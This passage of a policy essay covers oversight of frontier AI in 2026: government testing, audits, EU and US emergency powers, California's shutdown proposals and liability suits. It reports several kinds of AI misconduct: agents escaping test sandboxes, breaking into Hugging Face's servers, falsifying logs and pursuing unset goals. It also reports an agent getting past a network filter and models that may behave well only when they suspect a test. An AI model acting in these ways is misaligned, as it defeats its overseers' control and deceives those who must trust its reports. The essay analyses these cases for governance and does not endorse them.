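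Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, charges that this document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. SB 53 has a loophole that lets a company make its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another.

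### Government testers

Governments can also test models themselves, if they can get access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, tested Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026. The model completed all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, and in six of ten in later tests.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Even if the true rate had stayed at around 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how fast the model improved. They do show that it could complete the attack at all, which is usually the criterion for a capability threshold, but not that it could succeed against a real network with people defending it.

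AISI's findings gave the public an independent view, but Anthropic decided who could use the model. It first offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also limited Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners at first. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, and Anthropic's enterprise customers could use it without verification in a product that scans code for flaws. These were sensible ways to help defenders, but access widened a great deal in seven months, and no British or American official had to approve it.

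The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, and Congress has not given it the power to demand a model. AISI has no statutory powers either. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in 2025. A future administration could close it as easily.

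The EU is in a stronger legal position. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine developers that refuse access. The Commission still needs enough skilled staff to use these powers, and the doubts about models under development apply here too.

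### What tests cannot yet measure

Even a well-staffed authority would have trouble measuring the danger. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust.

A simple example shows how sensitive the measure becomes when a model outgrows the tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, the longest in the test, so its odds of success are four to one. The time horizon is the length at which the odds fall to one to one, and finding it means guessing how the odds change on tasks that nobody has included:

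| If doubling the length of a task... | the time horizon is |
|---|---|
| divides the odds by 4 | 16 hours |
| halves the odds | 32 hours |
| cuts the odds by about 30% | 128 hours |

Whether a legal threshold of, say, 40 hours would cover this model depends on the assumption. Adding longer tasks would fix the problem for a while, but they are expensive to build because skilled people have to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

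When tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, companies rely on judgement. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, complains that Anthropic's decision on that model's autonomy rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey has some value because employees use the model every day, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic used a deliberately weakened sandbox to put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. The lower rate could mean that the model behaves better in general, or only that it has learned to behave well when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 and its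 more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also relies on other evidence, such as records of how its staff use the models.

There is no agreed test for loss of control. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown as a subject for research, because the company considered its account of the danger too immature to set a threshold. Anthropic instead makes a structured argument. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Another is that, if a model had a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody had noticed, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

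An argument of this kind is probably the best available now, and critics can at least see which claims to challenge. But as a test, it is hard to fail. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty. Nobody outside the company had a standard for deciding whether "low" was accurate or acceptable.

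### Who checks the developer

Several remedies would bring in outsiders. They differ in who chooses the outsider, what that person gets to see and what happens if the findings are bad:

| Remedy | Who appoints and who pays | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | The developer hires an independent auditor | What a compliance audit requires | Possible penalties for breaking the law |
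| California SB 813 (bill, as introduced in 2025) | The state licenses private bodies; developers choose whether to seek certification | Set out in each body's plan | Loss of certification and of the protection in lawsuits that comes with it |
| California AB 1405 (bill, as introduced in 2025) | Auditors must register with the state; somebody else orders the audit | No new right of access | Nothing new for the developer |
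| Embedded evaluators (voluntary promise) | The company agrees to host them | Similar to an employee's | No legal consequence |
| White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary promise) | The company engages an outside auditor | Not fixed by law | No legal consequence |

The accord also calls for internal controls and a board committee. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the government cannot enforce it in court.

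Illinois has the only compulsory audit in the table, but an auditor there will mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. A yearly audit would also come late. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the audit would cover several models that customers had already been using.

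It also matters who picks the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Normally each plant hired its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported that plants met the pollution standard when they did not. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Measuring a chimney's emissions is much easier than judging an AI model, so the effect may be smaller for AI. But auditors have more room to please the client when the answer is a matter of judgement, which makes independent appointment more important.

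SB 813 would have only partly addressed the conflict. The state would have licensed the certifying bodies, but developers could still have chosen the most lenient one. Protection in lawsuits would have given companies a reason to take part, but it would have weakened the claims of people harmed by a wrongly certified model. AB 1405 was narrower. Its public register of auditors would have made dishonest ones easier to find, but the bill would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

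Access may matter even more than appointment, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that METR worked only from the company's internal risk report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR saw results for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted it.

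Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his response, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. This is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but it doesn't justify keeping them from an authority bound to secrecy, as tax and banking regulators are.

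Outside review can change a company's mind without legal force. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but a company that expected a damaging result could have declined.

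The limited supply of independent experts is another constraint. Of the people who wrote or advised on Ziosi and co-authors' report, one now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Some movement is healthy, since an inspector who has never worked on a frontier model would miss a lot. But it means conflict-of-interest rules have to be strict and public pay has to come closer to what the companies offer.

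On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger remedy than any in the table. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that under his plan, government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block a release, or even training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. In the best version, the state would assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. The evaluators would need to be inside the company while it trains a model, because at stage 4 a verdict that arrives after internal use has begun may be too late.

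## Orders to stop, and emergency response

If a test or an incident shows that a model is dangerous, somebody has to be able to stop it. How hard this is depends mainly on whether the developer still controls it. A developer in control can switch its model off in minutes, so an authority only needs the legal power to order this. If an agent has copied itself onto other people's computers, the developer may be unable to obey the order, however clear the law is.

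### The EU's corrective powers

Of the American and European laws on frontier models now in force, only the AI Act lets a regulator take a model off the market because of the risk it poses. The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. There are five steps:

1. Alert (Article 90). A panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office, with reasons, that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.
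2. Request for information (Article 91). The Commission can require the provider to hand over documents and anything else needed to check compliance.
3. Evaluation (Article 92). If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model.
4. Demand for measures (Article 93). The Commission can tell the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
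5. Fine (Article 101). A provider that breaks the rules, ignores a request or disobeys a demand risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act itself sets no time limit for any of these steps. The Commission must set a deadline in each request for information or access, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Commission could probably reach the fourth step in a few weeks if the company cooperated, but a company that disputed every request could make it take far longer.

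The Commission may not have to take the steps in order. Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation only when the Commission wants a provider to reduce a systemic risk. A demand to restrict or recall a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate", so in an emergency the Commission could argue that it may go straight to a restriction. This reading seems untested, and a provider would surely object that nobody can show a recall is necessary without evaluating the model. The Act also gives the Commission no express power to impose interim measures on a model while it investigates. The DSA, which gives it that power over online platforms, offers a precedent.

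The Commission has used only its power to request information. It sent the first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq, less than four weeks after the powers took effect. One set covered the security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, which is mostly a copyright matter. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation or a demand under Article 93. OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their break-ins arrived on 24 November, more than four months after agents got into Hugging Face's servers. This pace is tolerable for an inquiry into what went wrong but far too slow to stop an attack.

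Staffing is part of the problem. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only some of them enforce the rules, while others work on research funding or support for industry. The office's powers are also uneven. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system it supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. For the model itself, the summary lists only information requests and evaluations.

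### Recalling a model that nobody can buy

The July break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which cites the newspaper Roll Call. Article 93 would have been little use against such a model, however quickly the Commission acted. Withdrawing a product means stopping its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it for them, so neither measure would affect a model that has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission could forbid OpenAI from later selling the model in the EU, but that would not stop the agents running in an American data centre.

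A demand to reduce systemic risk would be more useful, because it could cover how the company isolates its tests. Article 93 also lets the Commission make a company's own promises binding, such as one to keep cybersecurity tests physically disconnected from the internet. A company under investigation might well agree to this to close the case. But both tools depend on the Act covering models in development, which lawyers dispute, and both would do more to prevent another incident than to end one already under way.

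### Two bills in Congress

An emergency order is a government's binding instruction to suspend or restrict a model at once. Two American bills would create one.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

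The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out each order, and officials would check afterwards through audits, data or visits. Orders would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might first tell a company to cut off some users, reduce the system's computing power or disable one capability. They could also require it to move dependent services to an earlier version of the model.

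| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence agencies |
| What triggers it | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident on a list, such as a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developer never intended; or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
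| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Not covered |
| Status | Bill | Bill, in committee |

The Kill Switch Act has the better list of triggers because several require no injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some of their logs and pursued a goal OpenAI never set, so their behaviour would match at least one item. But Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The July attack started in a test of an unreleased model. The attack arguably left the test when it reached Hugging Face's servers, but the bill still wouldn't cover a model that hadn't been offered to third parties.

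The bill's financial thresholds narrow its scope further. It covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from it in a year. This leaves out a start-up with a powerful model and no customers.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but "imminent catastrophic risk" is a hard standard to meet early. On 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of its software store, nobody had reason to expect a catastrophe within days. A good law would combine the FRONTIER Act's coverage with the Kill Switch Act's triggers.

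The Kill Switch Act sets a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so the maximum fine would be less than a fifth of its revenue. If it thought the order was mistaken, or feared losing its lead, it might pay the fine for a week rather than comply. The threat of a court order, with contempt proceedings against executives, would probably do more to make it obey.

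Neither bill has become law, and both lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, wants a vote before that date. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for frontier safety laws, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because Republicans hold the White House.

### Emergency powers that already exist

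No American statute now gives a federal official a clear power to make a developer switch off its own model. Several come close:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad. It might be useful against a foreign company's model and fits an accident in a Californian laboratory badly.
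- The Defense Production Act lets the president direct companies to put defence orders first and to allocate materials. The government could try to redirect a company's computing power under it, but Congress wrote the law to get things made, and a court might not accept it as a power to stop them.
- Export controls have already worked on AI. The directive of June 2026 cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. It left Anthropic free to keep running them.
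- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, can issue emergency directives, but only to civilian federal agencies.

A president facing a catastrophe would probably use whichever of these powers seemed to fit best and leave the courts to decide later whether that was legal. Companies might well obey, since few would want to be caught resisting. But officials would lose hours if they had to argue about jurisdiction, and their legal case would be weakest early on, before anyone had died.

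Britain also has no ordinary power to order an AI company to stop; the AI Security Institute can only ask. In a grave emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including disruption of communications. The regulations would have to be urgent and necessary, and would lapse after seven days without Parliament's approval and after 30 days in any case. No government has used this power. The regulations could apply to data centres in Britain but not to developers in San Francisco, where most of the relevant models are.

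### California's November recommendations

California's government now wants its own shutdown power. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. In the same order, he told agencies to speed up work under SB 813 and AB 1405, the measures on private verifiers and a register of auditors. Both are now law, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

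That press release of 18 November launched the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, whose proposal for emergencies goes beyond SB 1047. State officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They could step in only if the developer failed or refused to contain the danger itself. The order would stand while the developer challenged it, unless a court suspended it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

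Each large developer would also have to prepare a containment plan with its cloud providers. The plan would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Independent bodies would test the plans regularly to check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Regular testing may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company that has never practised a shutdown may discover during an emergency that hospitals rely on the model, or that the engineer with the right permissions can't be reached.

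The other recommendations fill gaps in SB 53:

- The state would set baseline safety standards.
- Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a wider range of incidents would count.
- Licensed auditors would assess models throughout training and use, and would give regulators their findings without redactions. The state might assign the auditors to companies.
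- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors.

None of this is binding yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation, which is not an endorsement of the shutdown power. Congress could also override a state law, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state rules on both audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of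 the Act's sponsors, has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not published the text.

### Pauses by consent

For now, the companies mostly decide for themselves whether to stop. They have paused work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August.

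OpenAI soon had to stop again. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI ended that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. AP linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

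The companies lost money and time through these pauses, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as publicity. The pauses also weaken the argument that an order to stop is impractical, since OpenAI showed that it can suspend most work on its best models at short notice.

But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to restart. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. A regulator might have believed so too, but it would have had no product schedule to protect and could have asked for proof that the new settings worked. The September pause has a similar weakness, because OpenAI promised to resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders had no say in how confident it should be.

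### When the developer has lost control

If an agent has instead left its developer's servers, rented computers elsewhere with stolen money and started copies of itself, switching off the original achieves little. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan. The response has to come from whoever controls the machines and networks the agent is using.

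Someone has to detect an AI agent before anyone can stop it. Bollinger and colleagues used 14 interviews with experts in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source intelligence to identify 12 kinds of trace that outsiders could look for. The most reliable signs in an agent's output were far more work than the task required and great sophistication used for a trivial purpose.

To catch an escaped agent, they focus mainly on inference, the running of a model to produce its output. An agent needs inference for every step of its reasoning, and a capable one needs specialised hardware that a small number of cloud companies control. Those companies can see unusual traffic, accounts and bills, but most aren't looking for runaway AI, and much of the evidence is private. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting unexpected connections or replication as low from public sources but high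 with regulatory access. They also say that open sources alone can't detect loss of control in real time. Even less is visible if the agent runs on its own hardware instead of a cloud service.

This is a strong reason to require cloud companies to report suspicious use of large amounts of computing power, much as banks report suspicious payments. The drawback is surveillance of ordinary customers, so monitoring should start with patterns of use and payment, before anyone reads the output of a customer's model.

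Once somebody has noticed the problem, one agency has to take charge. Under US plans for major cyber incidents, which date from a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI pursues the attacker and Homeland Security helps the victims. These plans are a useful start, but they are designed for human attackers whom the FBI can eventually identify and deter. The two bills would make matters slightly worse by putting different departments in charge of stopping the model.

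*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more complete system, modelled on the rules that followed the 2008 banking crisis. It covers models that developers use internally. Company staff, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would sort the reports by severity and pass each one to one of four specialist groups, covering cyber threats, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan agreed in advance for cutting network connections, revoking access and, in extreme cases, alerting the National Security Council. Mehta admits that neither of the US agencies he has in mind can currently compel companies to report incidents. He would start with a voluntary pilot and test it in exercises.

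Mehta also suggests measuring how much damage each internal model could do if it went wrong:

effective compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous model at the time, and R is its reach into other systems relative to the most widely used model. Both A and R range from 0 to 1. A model with a higher score would need stronger isolation and more testing.

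A model with C = 10^26 FLOP and A = 0.8 scores 8 × 10^23 in a sandbox where its reach, R, is 0.01. If it escapes and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 50 times as high, at 4 × 10^25. The low initial score would be dangerously reassuring, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for very capable models and would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes. The minimum is the more important safeguard, because a developer can't recalculate after an escape it hasn't noticed.

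The response also needs authority over data centres and networks, and existing law provides some of it. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked Microsoft Exchange servers without first asking their owners. A judge could probably authorise something similar against copies of an AI agent, at least in the United States. Cloud companies can also close accounts under their own terms of service. But a warrant has to describe what the FBI may delete, and an agent that rewrites its own code and moves every few hours would be a much harder target than fixed malware.

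In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered three cruder measures: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. He found that all three would do enormous damage, might fail anyway, and would need preparation that nobody has done.

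Finally, other governments have to be told about an AI incident, because copies of an agent could be running in 20 countries within a day. Officials in each country would need the same technical description to find them. After Chernobyl, states agreed to a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. There is no such treaty for AI, though the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September.

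### An attack that lasts five days

To see how these rules would perform, suppose an agent escapes from a test on day 0 and attacks companies until day 5. A victim notices on day 2. The developer realises on day 3 that the agent is its own, much sooner than OpenAI did in July. Assume the incident meets every legal definition and everyone takes the full time allowed. For the EU, assume the Commission sends questions the day it gets the developer's report, allows two weeks for a reply and needs three weeks for an evaluation.

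| Step | Status | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's early warning under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive (24 hours; important sectors only) | Law | 3 |
| Developer's report under California's proposal (48 hours) | Recommendation | 5 |
| Developer's report to New York (72 hours) | Law from 1 January 2027 | 6 |
| Developer's report under the FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | Bill | 6 |
| Developer's report under the EU Code of Practice (5 days) | Voluntary code | 8 |
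| Developer's report under the AI Kill Switch Act (15 days) | Bill | 18 |
| Developer's report to California (15 days) | Law | 18 |
| Reply to the Commission's questions | Law, with an assumed deadline | 22 |
| End of the Commission's evaluation | Law, with an assumed length | 43 |

The attack would be over before current law required any developer to report it. The shutdown orders proposed in Washington and Sacramento could take effect within hours, but officials who relied on developers' reports might not know a shutdown was needed until day 5 at the earliest. The Kill Switch Act is particularly odd because it pairs an emergency power with a 15-day reporting deadline.

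The deadlines are maximums, and a responsible company would call on day 3, but it would probably have shut the system down already. An order therefore helps most when a developer knows of a danger but disagrees about it, or wants to restart too soon. Both can happen before any attack begins, as they did in the first week of July.

This suggests a rule that applies without an official's order. If an agent takes control of the equipment meant to contain it, the developer should have to suspend the test immediately, tell the authority the same day and get permission before restarting. Mehta includes a version in which certain test results would tighten controls automatically. The rule would have kept the cyber tests off after 5 July until OpenAI could show an inspector that its agents were contained. It would sometimes stop harmless work for a few days, which seems a small drawback. It would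 still fail if the developer didn't notice the takeover, and at stage 4 no order would help once the agent was beyond anyone's reach.

### Abuse and wrongful shutdown

Critics worry that governments would misuse such powers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks officials very probably could not use the Kill Switch Act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and would more likely use it "in the wrong ways", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

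Thierer is right about speed if officials depend on 15-day reports, but that is a reason to shorten the deadline. His point about minimum standards applies to most safety law, and it is less persuasive because competition did not keep the agents of three leading companies out of other people's systems.

The risk that a government will misuse emergency orders deserves more weight. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label in March. An administration willing to use a security power in a contract dispute might also use an emergency order to punish a company, or to silence a popular chatbot before an election.

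Even an honest official will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that shutting down a widely used model for three days costs its users and developer $3 billion, that the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that a shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing it. The order is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above

3 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.6%

Waiting for strong evidence would be a mistake when the danger is this large. But almost any official could claim to believe in a risk of 0.6%, so the calculation does little to restrain abuse. Restraining it requires limits on what an order can do and how long it lasts.

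California's report includes sensible safeguards for orders to stop. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate every order afterwards. The Kill Switch Act also requires proportionate measures and lets a company ask for a review. Letting the company control the switch helps too, because a remote control in a government building would attract hackers.

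Neither proposal seems to guarantee a fast independent review, as US aviation law does. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency is real, and the board must decide within five days. A stop order for AI could work the same way, and could also expire unless a judge or an expert panel renewed it. The reviewers would need security clearances and their own engineers, or they would defer to whichever side had more technical staff.

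Compensation is harder to design. Officials would hesitate when they most needed to act if the state had to pay for every mistaken shutdown, but without any compensation a small company could go bankrupt because of someone else's error. A reasonable compromise would be to pay only when officials acted in bad faith or ignored evidence they already had, and to treat other losses as a cost of running an AI system that could have done far more damage.

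## Making developers pay for harm

The law can give developers a reason to take care by making them pay for the harm they cause. It doesn't have to order specific precautions, and the payments also compensate victims. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of doing $100 million of damage to outsiders, and a better sandbox costing $2 million would cut that chance to 1%. The sandbox would prevent $4 million of expected damage, so a liable developer would expect to save money by buying it, even if no official knew enough about sandboxes to require one.

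Senator Josh Hawley used this argument at a hearing on 30 September 2026. He predicted that companies would take more care in training their agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

In a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. In both cases the defendant is the company, whatever its software did. A former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told a discussion reported by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

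### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. No court has ruled on his claims. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable"
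- told the public that it ran such tests under strict control, while breaking its own internal policies
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems
- obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about

Part of the third allegation is supported by OpenAI's own technical report, which says staff looked into an alert on 27 June and advised against stopping the test. Other details are open to dispute. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after hearing of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report describes an internal alert on 19 July, a day before the two companies compared evidence.

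The most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could mean anything from an agent that opened a forbidden website to one that attacked a stranger, so nobody can judge how serious the cases were without a list of them.

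Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations whose security its models had bypassed or whose services the models might have disrupted.

The lawsuit may be the best way to get that list. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A judge can order a party to hand over far more before trial, including internal documents that developers don't have to include in SB 53 incident reports.

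OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His point about selective enforcement is fair, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems, but it is a weaker defence in court. In 1932, an American appeals court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless, and held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios even though few tugs had them.

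### What the state gains and loses by using general law

The complaint's caption cites two general laws and does not cite SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state's nuisance argument is that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

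SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. California's emergency office had already decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, and the statute doesn't set a minimum standard for containing a model. The general laws apply even without casualties, and they cover the company's internal tests as well as its products. The state may still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs enforce other statutes.

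The general laws also have drawbacks. A judge will have to decide what safeguards are adequate for a frontier model, with little guidance from the legislature, in a case that could take years. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception, so other developers' lawyers may now advise them to promise less. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though they can make it vague.

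Public nuisance is an uncertain basis for a lawsuit because courts disagree about how far it extends. Paint makers that lost a public nuisance case in California agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards dealing with old lead paint. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids. But public nuisance has an advantage for AI cases because a court can order a company to end a danger before it hurts anyone.

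Bonta is asking for such an order. He also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

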